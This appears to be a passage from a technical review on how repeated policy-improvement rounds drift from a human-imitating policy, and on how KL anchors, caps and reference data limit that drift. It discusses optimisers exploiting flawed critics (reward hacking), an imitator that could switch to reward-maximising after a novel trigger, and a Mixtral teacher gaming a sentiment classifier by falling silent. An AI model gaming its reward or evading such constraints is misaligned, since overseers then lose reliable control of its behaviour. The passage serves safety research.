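The algorithm also has a rule to stop when the estimated G falls below 2ε/3, where ε is the shortfall of the nearly greedy policy. Until then, every round raises the value by at least ε²/(72R). The value can't exceed R, so the loop stops within 72R²/ε² rounds, which is 7,200 for R = 1 and ε = 0.1.

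It stops because the critic detects almost no further gain. At that point no policy has an average advantage of 2ε or more, so the result is near the critic's optimum, at least in the situations that the current policy visits often. Stopping does not depend on the distance from the human, and a more accurate critic makes the rule a weaker restraint. With γ = 0.9 and the smallest mixing rate that the rule permits, 7,200 rounds would leave the human a weight of about 0.25%. With a critic ten times as accurate, the limit is 720,000 rounds and the remaining weight is about 10⁻²⁶.

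Later work on the method has the same aim. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) extends the method's improvement guarantees to any kind of function approximator, because approximate methods without such guarantees can oscillate or even converge to the worst policy.

### Trust regions

TRPO and PPO adapt this idea to neural networks by limiting how much the policy changes each round. A trust region is the range of policies around the current one where an engineer trusts the critic's estimates. TRPO often caps each round's KL divergence at 0.01 nats.

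These limits exist because the current policy collected the data. The estimated advantages apply to the situations that policy visits, and a very different policy would visit others. A short step keeps the estimates relevant. The new policy then collects new data, the engineer refits the critic, and the region moves to surround the new policy, so it may eventually no longer contain the human demonstrator's policy.

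At 0.01 nats a round, ten rounds in the same direction are enough to move the policy about 1 nat. PPO usually limits the growth of an action's probability to 20% a round, though it enforces this only loosely. Even if the limit held exactly, a one-in-a-million action could become near-certain in 76 rounds, and training runs often have many more rounds than that. Trust regions also make each step more likely to be a real improvement by the critic's measure, which makes the critic's optimum easier to reach.

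### Stopping before the true reward falls

A cap would be more useful if engineers could work out when further improvement starts to do harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives such a stopping point. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The paper compares a proxy, the reward that engineers can write down, with a true reward that nobody can write down. In this setting, the proxy is the critic.

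Their method represents policies and rewards geometrically. Each policy is a point in a space with many dimensions, and its coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later decisions discounted. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which total reward rises fastest. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

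But frequencies can't be negative and have to be consistent with one another, so the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. When the optimizer hits a face, it has to turn and slide along it. Let φ be the angle between its new direction and the proxy's, and θ the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the worst case the two angles add up, and the true reward rises only if φ + θ < 90°, which is the same as

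cos φ > sin θ.

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance, as a fraction of the fastest possible gain. An engineer can watch this fraction and stop optimizing when it falls below sin θ, which is 17% for θ = 10° and 50% for θ = 30°. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping there prevents the true reward from falling if θ is correct. They also prove that the chosen policy has the best worst-case true reward of any policy along the path if the gain per unit of distance keeps falling as optimization continues.

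In tests on small grid worlds, trees and random decision problems with up to 512 situations, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, but never fell with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle would fall, even if most of the others would still rise.

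The guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within the assumed angle θ. Otherwise, the result can be as bad as unrestrained optimization. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from how the proxy was learned or from expert judgments of the true reward.

The experiments also started from policies that choose at random, not from a person. The underlying theorem compares any two policies, so an engineer could use it to check whether the current policy might be worse than the human. But the angle doesn't depend on how rarely the human does something. In the exploit example the angle is about 145 degrees, so the rule would forbid even the first round, even though that round nearly doubled the true value.

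*Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026), which studies programs that refine a plan before acting, proves that watching the training curves can't, in general, replace checking the angle. It constructs pairs of tasks on which the optimizer's own cost falls in exactly the same way, but success peaks at different points. A rule based only on the cost has to stop at the same point in both tasks, so it is wrong in at least one. The exploit example has the same property. If the exploit were truly worth 2 instead of −10, the critic's scores would be identical in every round, but the best policy would be the last one.

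Evidence about the true outcome has to come from another source, such as people who check a sample of the work without using the critic. Even then, choosing when to stop by watching the results complicates any guarantee. *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) explains that, in optimization with noisy data, a guarantee for one predetermined moment doesn't automatically cover a moment chosen after seeing the run. Fixing the number of steps in advance keeps the guarantee valid but is usually very conservative, while stopping rules that respond to the run generally have no guarantee. If engineers test every round on the same small sample and keep the best, the sample also becomes a second critic, and its chance errors influence which round they choose.

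### Who sets the cap?

Someone has to choose the number of rounds, and the critic can't be used to set it. The quantilizer guarantee suggests one way to choose. Suppose the human causes a disaster in one decision out of a million, and the firm can accept one in ten thousand. The disaster rate may then rise by a factor of 100, which allows two rounds of top-10% quantilizing, or three rounds of best-of-4 (a factor of 64) but not four (a factor of 256). The human's disaster rate is hard to estimate, though, because a record of 50,000 decisions would probably contain no disasters.

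Keeping to the chosen number of rounds is a separate problem, because the critic's score keeps rising and another round always seems justified. Sessa and colleagues say one advantage of their repeated method is that engineers do not have to choose a level of regularization beforehand. That is convenient for training, but it leaves the limit up to whoever decides when to stop.

A cap can also fail without anyone breaking it, if each project counts its rounds from a different π0. A team might run three rounds of best-of-4, release the model, and use it as the starting policy for the next project, which again allows three rounds. Four such projects would total twelve rounds, equivalent to best-of-16,777,216 from the first human policy, with a KL limit of 15.6 nats.

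The policy can also get around a cap through its own actions. MIRI raises this objection to agents that aim only for a good enough result, since building a full optimizer can be an effective way to reach that result. A quantilizer avoids this problem as long as people rarely build such optimizers. But if a person would start an unrestricted optimization in one case out of 10,000, two rounds of top-10% selection could raise that to one in 100.

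It is more reliable to store a copy of the first imitator, π0, and measure how far the current policy has moved from it. Engineers can sample actions from the current policy, πk, and average log πk(a) − log π0(a). This estimates the KL divergence from π0, regardless of how many rounds, projects or refitted critics came in between. They can then stop when the estimate reaches a fixed limit. The average can stay low even if the policy occasionally takes a disastrous action, so they would still need to examine individual actions that have become much more likely than they were under π0.

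## Does tying every round to the original human policy work?

A stored copy of π0 can do more than measure how far the policy has moved. Engineers can build it into the training objective, so that every round looks for the policy that maximizes

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

The reference policy here is a fixed anchor, because it stays the original human policy in every round. As with a single improvement step, the solution is a soft step from the human, here of size 1/β:

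π(a) = π0(a) · exp(A(a)/β) / Z.

The previous iterate doesn't appear in this formula, so if the critic's scores stay the same, every round has the same solution. In the three-action example with β = 1, the loop stays where the unanchored loop was after one round, with a true value nearly twice the human's.

A limit on the distance follows from a short comparison. The human's own policy is always one of the candidates, and it pays no penalty. The best policy must do at least as well:

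average score of π − β · KL(π ‖ π0) ≥ average score of π0.

Rearranging gives

KL(π ‖ π0) ≤ (gain in average score) / β ≤ w / β,

where w is again the spread of the critic's scores. The number of rounds appears nowhere in this argument. The limit also holds if training only finds an approximate solution, as long as that solution beats the human on the penalized objective. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training on automatically checked answers, reaches the same conclusion for exact gradient ascent that starts at the reference policy.

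The same study adds that the penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when the reference policy assigns two outputs equal probability, only the critic's scores determine which one the anchored policy prefers. If the critic ranks the worse output higher, the anchored policy prefers it too.

The anchor stops the loop, but β determines where it stops. With β = 1/3, the three-action loop stops where the unanchored one was after three rounds, which is already much worse than the human. With β = 1/8, the exploit makes up 96.8% of actions. The limit on distance from the human, w/β, is then 16 nats, but no policy in that example can be more than 6.9 nats away, so the limit excludes no policy.

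### When the critic is refitted every round

In a task with many decisions, the objective becomes the total reward minus β times the sum of the KL divergences at each decision. The critic must also include these penalties, so the value of a situation is the expected future reward minus the expected future penalties. Engineers evaluate the current policy by this measure, take an anchored step, and repeat.

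This is policy iteration on a modified task. The policy improvement theorem still applies, so the penalized value never falls from one round to the next. The loop ends at the policy that is best after penalties, whose values satisfy

V(s) = β · log Σ π0(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β).

In ordinary policy iteration, V(s) would be the highest Q(s, a). Here, an action's contribution also depends on how often the human takes it. With discounting, the equation has only one solution, so the starting policy doesn't affect where the loop ends. The comparison with the human works for whole tasks too: the total divergence is at most the range of total rewards divided by β. (If rewards are discounted, the divergence at later decisions counts for less in the same proportion.)

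The A-B-C task has a safe reward of 1 and a plan worth 10 that the human completes once in 200 attempts. The anchored loop settles at these policies:

| β | Takes the safe reward | Completes the plan | Gets nothing | KL divergence over the task (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 53.4% | 3.2% | 43.3% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 52.4% | 10.5% | 37.1% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 40.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% | 1.28 |
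| 1 | 1.2% | 98.3% | 0.4% | 5.13 |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.30 |

With β = 1, the anchor makes hardly any difference. As a rough rule, the policy mostly follows a plan once the plan's extra reward exceeds β · log(1/p), where p is how often the human completes it. Here p is 1/200, so the threshold is log 200, or about 5.3, and the plan's reward is 9 higher than the safe reward.

The length of the plan now matters, which it didn't for greedy policy iteration. With five places like B in a row, the anchored loop with β = 1 settles on completing the plan only 0.6% of the time. But a reward of 20 instead of 10 would raise that to 99%, because the reward needed to overcome the anchor grows only with the logarithm of the plan's rarity.

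### Two kinds of penalty in optimization theory

Mathematicians have studied both kinds of penalty outside reinforcement learning. The proximal point method penalizes distance from the previous iterate, while Tikhonov regularization penalizes distance from a fixed point.

Suppose a policy is a number x, the human is at 0, and the score −(x − 10)²/2 peaks at 10. The penalty is β/2 times the squared distance, with β = 1. The proximal point method, which penalizes distance from the previous policy, moves to 5, then 7.5, 8.75 and 9.4, and approaches 10. Tikhonov regularization, which penalizes distance from the human, moves to 5 and stays there.

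When the proximal loop stops moving, its penalty and the penalty's slope are both zero, so it can stop only where the score is flat, which is at the peak. At the Tikhonov solution, the score still slopes upward, but the penalty slopes down just as steeply.

Raising β to 9 makes the proximal loop cover only a tenth of the remaining distance each round, but the loop still approaches 10. The same change moves the Tikhonov solution back to 1. Policy mirror descent penalizes leaving the previous iterate, so it behaves like the proximal method, and a stronger penalty slows the loop without changing where it ends. Engineers can also undo the effect of a fixed anchor by lowering β toward zero during training, since the solution then moves toward the unpenalized optimum.

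### Anchors that move part of the way

Some reference policies change between rounds but still differ from the previous iterate. If the critic is fixed, we can compare them using only the cumulative step size S.

Suppose the reference drifts toward the latest policy, covering a fraction μ of the gap in log probabilities after each round. The policy is always one step of size 1/β ahead of its reference, so the reference advances by μ/β every round. After k rounds,

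S = (1 + (k − 1) · μ) / β.

This grows without limit for any μ above zero, so a slow drift only delays the round in which the exploit overtakes the good action. With β = 1 and μ = 0.1, that happens in round 37 instead of round 5.

Now suppose that engineers instead pull the latest policy back a fraction c of the way toward the human, again in log probabilities, and then take a step of size η from there. The cumulative step size follows

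S after the round = (1 − c) · S before the round + η.

It rises toward η/c and never exceeds it, because at that point the pull-back cancels the whole step.

| Reference policy (each step has size 1) | S after 10 rounds | S after 100 rounds | Limit on S | Exploit after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Latest policy, pulled back by half | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.2% |
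| Latest policy, pulled back by a tenth | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 | 99.6% |
| Drifting toward the policy by a tenth | 1.9 | 10.9 | none | 99.8% |
| Previous iterate | 10 | 100 | none | over 99.9% |

The third row is bounded, but too loosely to help. After ten rounds, the drifting anchor looks safer than the one pulled back by a tenth, so a short trial could easily lead to the wrong choice.

Engineers can also create a pull toward the human by using two penalties at once, with weight β1 on moving away from the previous iterate and weight β2 on moving away from the human policy. The solution has c = β2/(β1 + β2) and η = 1/(β1 + β2), so the limit η/c is 1/β2. The first penalty affects how fast the loop converges but not where it ends, so engineers can keep it as a trust region for stability without weakening the anchor to the human policy.

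If they refit the critic each round, the formula for S no longer fixes the policy, but the limit survives in another form. The KL divergence at any one decision is at most η · w/c, where w is the largest spread of scores in any round. (In practice, engineers often average network weights instead of log probabilities, and these formulas then hold only approximately.)

Restarting each round's training from the original network weights is a different measure, and it sets no bound by itself. Suppose engineers collect improved behaviour from the round-seven policy, reload the weights of π0, and train them until they reproduce that behaviour. The result is the round-eight policy, with the exploit at 96.8%, because training continues until the model matches the data, wherever it started. Very short training would keep the model near π0, but the limit would then come from the number of updates and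 the learning rate. A model that continues from its latest weights also stays bounded if its objective includes a fixed penalty for moving away from π0.

### Mixing human data into every round

Engineers can also anchor the loop through its training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop that may already be running on the internet. An image service such as Midjourney shows a user four pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and later models train on the enlarged pictures.

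In their model, the generator produces K candidates and a person picks one, with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The next generator learns to reproduce the picks. Nobody trains on the reward directly, and the generator never sees the rejected pictures. The average of exp(reward) still rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K · variance of exp(reward) / highest exp(reward).

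The average reward can stop rising only when all outputs have the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this average approaches its maximum and that the variance of the reward goes to zero. If the first generator gives the top-rewarded outputs some probability, the loop converges to the first generator's distribution restricted to those outputs. With very many candidates, each round becomes a soft step of size 1. They conclude that t rounds are then equivalent to one round of reward training with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the first generator. Selection and retraining are therefore enough to create the unbounded loop.

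The second half of their analysis adds reference data, either real data or samples from the first generator, to every round. Let u be its share of the training data. The generator starts at the reference distribution, π0, and after every round satisfies

KL(πk ‖ π0) ≤ log( u / (1 − K · (1 − u)) ), provided u > (K − 1)/K.

The limit exists because picking one of K candidates makes any output at most K times as likely. If no output was more than M times as likely as under the reference before a round, no output is more than u + (1 − u) · K · M times as likely afterwards. When (1 − u) · K is below 1, no output ever becomes more than u/(1 − K(1 − u)) times as likely as under the reference, and the KL limit is the logarithm of that bound. With four candidates and 80% reference data, the bound is four, so the expected hidden cost is at most four times the reference's, as it would be for a 0.25-quantilizer.

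The condition on u is strict. More than half of the data must be reference data when choosing between two candidates, more than 75% when choosing among four, and more than 95% when choosing among twenty.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each round, a generator pretrained on the 50,000 training images produced 50,000 new ones, and simulated choices selected 2,500 of them for retraining. When the reward was five times a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence regardless of class, the class proportions still grew steadily more uneven, because its confidence was higher for some classes than others.

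With two-thirds real data, the proportions stayed roughly uniform while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Filtering reduced 50,000 images to 2,500, which suggests that each image kept was chosen from twenty candidates. If so, this run was well outside the theorem's condition, and the loop stayed stable even though the theorem didn't guarantee it.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove a stronger result under the same condition, and allow for people who disagree with one another. The loop converges to a single distribution from any start, and its distance from that distribution is multiplied by at most K · (1 − u) each round. They leave open whether the loop converges with a finite number of candidates and a smaller share of reference data.

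They also compare how the loops respond to errors in the reward. Without reference data, an arbitrarily small error can change which outputs score highest, so that the loop ends at a completely different set of outputs. With two candidates and 80% reference data, an error of up to 0.1 in any reward changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1.7 percentage points, however long the loop runs.

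For infinitely many candidates, Zhao and colleagues give the final distribution explicitly:

π(a) = π0(a) · u / (1 − (1 − u) · exp(A(a)) / c),

where c is the average of exp(A) under the final distribution. Applied to the three-action example, the formula shows how quickly this kind of anchor can fail. With 90% human data, the exploit settles at 0.23% of actions. With 80% it settles at 4.6%, and with 50% at 40%. The exploit behaves rather like an infection. Each round of selection multiplies it by about six while it is rare, and mixing then scales it down by 1 − u. If the product is above 1, the exploit spreads until it has become common enough to raise the average it competes against.

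Reference data also protects less when some of the people choosing outputs are hostile. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays users to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If the hostile users' preferences oppose those of genuine users, training is no longer guaranteed to improve on the real data, even when real data is included in every round. They conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defence.

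Genuine preferences can also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), people gradually come to like what the model shows them, so the critic changes with the policy. Without reference data, an output with a large enough early advantage takes over. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the model produced over 95% airplanes by round 20 when simulated users initially preferred airplanes, and it shifted toward cats when they initially preferred cats. With 90% real data, both runs kept all ten classes in nearly equal proportions.

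Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data makes the final state independent of the start, but their sufficient condition is extremely conservative. At the experiment's settings, it would require a synthetic share below about one in ten billion, whereas the experiment used a 10% synthetic share. They show that the choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. With 50% real data spread evenly, four classes ended up below a target of 8% each, while only 33% real data, chosen to favour those classes, kept all four above the target at a slightly higher total cost.

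### When the anchor is only an imitation

These calculations have all used π0 for both the human and the model that imitates the human. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the difference between the two could make the anchor ineffective once the optimizer is capable enough.

With KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, two policies can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. Suppose the human never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. The human is then only 0.001 nats from the imitator. A policy identical to the imitator is 0 nats from it but infinitely far from the human, because it sometimes takes an action the human never takes.

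The gap matters most in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe the human's behaviour and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that predicts the human well has a longer version with an added instruction to pursue maximum reward once some event happens that has never happened before. Past data can't reduce the longer program's weight relative to the original, because the two have made identical predictions so far.

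The imitator must therefore give the longer program some weight, about 2⁻⁵⁰ of the original's if the instruction adds 50 bits. After the event, a policy that pursues maximum reward is at most about 35 nats from the imitator. That limit applies to the whole future, however many decisions follow, even though the real human might never behave that way.

More human data helps very little. The agent can wait for an event that is both new and simple to describe, since simple events need only short instructions. As data accumulate, the simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. Tying every round to the original human policy keeps the penalty for switching behavior after such an event constant, but each round gives the agent another chance to find the switch with the lowest penalty.

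Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this effect in a language model. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, played a student in a conversation. A second policy, also built on Mixtral, played the teacher and was rewarded when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. They designed the teacher's network so that its KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

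The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to produce empty replies that the classifier scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. It used most of its KL budget at the start to become silent, and staying silent then used almost none. Longer episodes did not make silence less frequent, and with a 20-nat budget they made it more frequent. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

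An allowance of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the imitator does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers fall silent like this less often than Mixtral's simulated teachers do, which would put the trained policy further from people than from Mixtral. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. An allowance this large would permit strange behaviour even if the imitator copied the human perfectly, so the experiment is better evidence that 10 nats is a lot than that imitation error caused the behaviour. They acknowledge that Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator and that the experiment doesn't test whether high-reward policies are generally simple.

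Other measures of distance are not necessarily safer. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that optimizing a flawed reward under a limit on this distance makes only the actions that are optimal for that reward more likely, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of the human.

Their alternative is a cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three descriptions give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

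Cohen and colleagues can guarantee, with any desired probability below 1, that the set contains the true description. When it does, the cautious imitator never overestimates how likely the human is to take an action. A policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the human, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The probability of asking for help also shrinks over time, fast enough that the sum of its cubes is finite. The exact method takes far too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues call finding a practical approximation an open problem. They suggest an ensemble of models as a first step but hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic.

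### When the critic's errors have heavy tails

The limit w/β also assumes that the critic's scores have a finite range. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine unbounded scores. They write the critic's score as the true value plus an error and ask how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential, and financial returns are a common example.

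If scores under π0 have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to π0. Suppose a score above t has probability 1/t³ under π0. Let the new policy produce scores above 10,000 once in 1,000 outputs and otherwise act like π0. The average score rises by about 10, and the KL divergence from π0 is about 0.02 nats. If the policy instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If scores under π0 followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the first policy's divergence would be about 50,000 nats.

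The penalized objective then has no best policy, because another policy can always score higher with less divergence. In the closed form, Z is infinite for every β. If the extreme scores come from errors, the true value stays about the same as under π0. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They expect that limiting the divergence directly wouldn't help much either, because the policy can keep raising its score by making its rare exploits more extreme.

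The result is different if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. In that case, the true value grows without limit as engineers weaken the penalty, provided it has no upper limit. But independence is hard to justify, and weaker conditions don't always guarantee the same result. Kwa and colleagues construct a case where the errors average zero at every true value but are large only for mediocre outputs, so selecting for very high scores yields mediocre outputs.

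Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for language. The scores of randomly generated and model-written texts looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search found some high-scoring texts, but all of them were extremely improbable. Using the highest-scoring text in 1% of outputs would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. They did not rule out more extreme scores elsewhere, since no search can cover all possible texts.

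*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies errors that depend on the true value. It models optimization as selecting outputs whose score exceeds a rising threshold, without a KL penalty. If the true value and the error both follow bell curves and the true value varies more, the true value keeps rising even when the two are correlated. With heavy-tailed errors, dependence can cause harm instead of just preventing improvement. The paper constructs a case where the largest errors accompany the worst outputs, so selection drives the true value to its minimum.

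Bounding the scores prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because w is then finite and the limit w/β applies again. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a merely large one.

Engineers can instead change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares KL divergence with higher-order Rényi divergences, which penalize large increases in an action's probability more heavily. In experiments where the critic's scores were made heavy-tailed, training with a KL penalty first raised and then lowered a separate measure of quality. With higher-order penalties, quality rose more steadily with the critic's score. At infinite order, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor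 by which any action has become more likely, so limiting it to log(1/q) imposes the same cap as a q-quantilizer and the same limit on hidden harm. If every round applies that cap relative to π0, the limit doesn't loosen over successive rounds.

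## What happens in games and simulated control?

Researchers have run both anchored and unanchored loops on board games and simulated robots. The experiments bear on whether the return (the total reward the policy collects) went up and whether the policy stayed near the demonstrator. A loop can raise the return while moving the policy far from the demonstrator, or keep the policy close without raising the return.

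### Search with a human anchor

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move units around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They reveal their orders simultaneously. A player needs 18 centres to win outright, which is very hard without help from rivals. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves alone. If nobody wins, a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. Seven equally strong players would each average 14.3%.

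AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, because in a two-player game with one winner, a good enough policy learned through self-play is hard for any opponent to beat. That guarantee doesn't apply to a game with seven players who sometimes have to cooperate. A program that practises only with copies of itself may learn conventions that no human shares.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a search method, piKL, that penalizes departure from a network trained to imitate people. On each turn, the program lists up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player and simulates the turn many times. In each simulation, a player picks a set of orders a with probability proportional to

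exp( (Q(a) + λ · log π0(a)) / (κ + λ) ).

Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, π0 is the imitation network, λ is the penalty weight, and κ shrinks toward zero as the simulations continue. Once κ is negligible, the expression becomes π0(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which is a soft step of size 1/λ from the fixed anchor π0. The KL divergence from π0 is therefore again at most the highest possible reward divided by λ.

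Suppose people choose one set of orders 20 times as often as another. The search will make the two equally likely only if the rarer one raises the expected score by λ · log 20. That is 30 percentage points for λ = 0.1 but only 0.3 points for λ = 0.001, so the weaker penalty has little effect unless the expected scores are nearly equal.

With λ = 0.1, the search predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitator. With a milder penalty, λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

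In chess and Go, adding a little search to an imitation network made it better at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues took a chess network that imitates players rated around 1900 and added a tree search of 50 simulations per move, guided by the same network. The constant c in the search rule sets how strongly the search favours the network's own moves. The network alone predicted 53.2% of the players' moves, while the search predicted 54.3% with c = 2 and 52.4% with c = 0.5. In Go, the network alone predicted 57.8%, and the search predicted 58.5% with c = 2 and 57.1% with c = 0.5. Some settings that improved prediction also won over 90% of games against the network alone. Strong players calculate ahead, and an imitation network captures that poorly, so a small departure from the network's choices can bring the program closer to how people play.

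### The same search in every round

These programs searched during play but didn't learn from the search. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that does learn from its search. It trains through self-play much as AlphaGo Zero does, but with a version of piKL in place of the tree search. The human imitation policy in the penalty stays the same throughout training.

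In one change, each simulated player draws λ at random from a set, so the program plays against both cautious and ambitious opponents. The researchers trained one agent, Diplodocus-High, with λ of 0.01 or 0.1, and another, Diplodocus-Low, with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1.

They then entered four agents in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six humans, all anonymous. The researchers also tested a larger set of agents against a pool of other programs:

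| Agent | Role of human play in training | Score against programs | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Fixed anchor in every round | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Fixed anchor in every round | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | The six opponents imitate people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting networks; self-play never uses the updated policy | 20% | not entered |
| DNVI | Starting networks only | 15% | not entered |
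| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Among the 43 participants that played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first on an Elo scale, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. Three expert players, who didn't know which agent was which, each chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

The standard errors against people are three to four percentage points, so the gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is fairly secure, but the gap to BRBot is less than one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results don't conclusively show Diplodocus to be better than the best humans. (The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.)

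DORA began from random networks, so its poor result doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor. DNVI is a closer comparison because it started from networks that imitate people, then trained by self-play with nothing to keep it close to human play. It scored barely more than an equal share, so starting from human play was not enough to get a good score in games with a mix of players. DNVI-NPU kept its updated policy out of the self-play games to limit drift, and did better.

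Bakhtin and colleagues measured how close each network stayed to human play by checking how often its top choice matched a human's in about 630 games that the imitator had not trained on. DORA and DNVI moved away from human play as training continued, while Diplodocus-High kept matching human choices at a high rate and improved its score. This is good evidence that a fixed anchor keeps real networks close to human play through many rounds of distillation.

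It is weaker evidence about the agent that people actually faced. After the first turn, that agent chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001. At this weight, an order that people choose a twentieth as often as another needs only 0.03 percentage points more in expected score to become equally likely. The theoretical limit on the agent's divergence is 10,000 nats per turn, which is too high to restrict it. Human play mainly affected the agent through the networks that proposed its candidate orders and through its expectations of the other players. BRBot had no penalty on its own moves but still did respectably because it trained against imitations of people.

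Diplomacy also has a correct reward, since the rules determine the score. The experiment shows that an anchor can preserve cooperation with people, but it doesn't test whether an anchor stops a policy from exploiting a flawed reward.

### One step or many, from fixed recordings

Errors in the critic matter much more in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recordings, because the program can't try a new policy to see whether the critic's estimate was right. The usual test is D4RL, a collection of recordings, mostly of simulated robots. The demonstrators are often other programs, from random controllers to well-trained ones. Scores are scaled so that a random controller gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

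Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared their one-step method with two that repeat the improvement. The multi-step version runs several full rounds and refits the critic each time. The iterative version alternates tiny updates of the critic and the policy. All three penalize KL divergence from the original recorded behaviour, and the researchers tried six settings for each. Averaged over three simulated robots (a running "cheetah", a hopper and a two-legged walker), the scores were:

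| Source of the recordings | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained controller | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Partly trained and expert controllers | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random controller | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Except on random data, repetition lowered the average return even though every round had a fixed anchor.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues call one cause iterative error exploitation. Suppose the critic makes an error ε at each situation and action, and the errors stay the same from round to round because the recordings do. The critic's estimate is then

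estimated value = true value + average of (ε0 + γ · ε1 + γ² · ε2 + …),

where ε0, ε1 and so on are the errors at the actions the policy goes on to take. The errors behave exactly like an extra reward. Each round moves the policy toward actions with positive errors, and the next critic adds up more of them.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that γ = 0.99 and the critic overrates one action by 0.1 every time the policy takes it. If the demonstrator takes it in 5% of decisions, the total overestimate is 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5. A policy that always takes it has a total overestimate of 10, which is twenty times as large even though the critic's error at the action is the same.

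Brandfonbrener and colleagues demonstrated this on a small grid with one good square and many bad ones whose rewards were noisy. In 100 recorded journeys, a few bad squares looked good by chance. The first improved policy was the best, and later ones did worse because the false rewards had spread across the grid. On the simulated cheetah, they tested the explanation by training new critics on separate recordings. The new critics did not overestimate in the same way, so reusing the same data caused at least part of the problem. But their errors tended to grow as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour. The researchers treat this movement as a second cause, since the recordings contain less and less evidence about what the new policy does.

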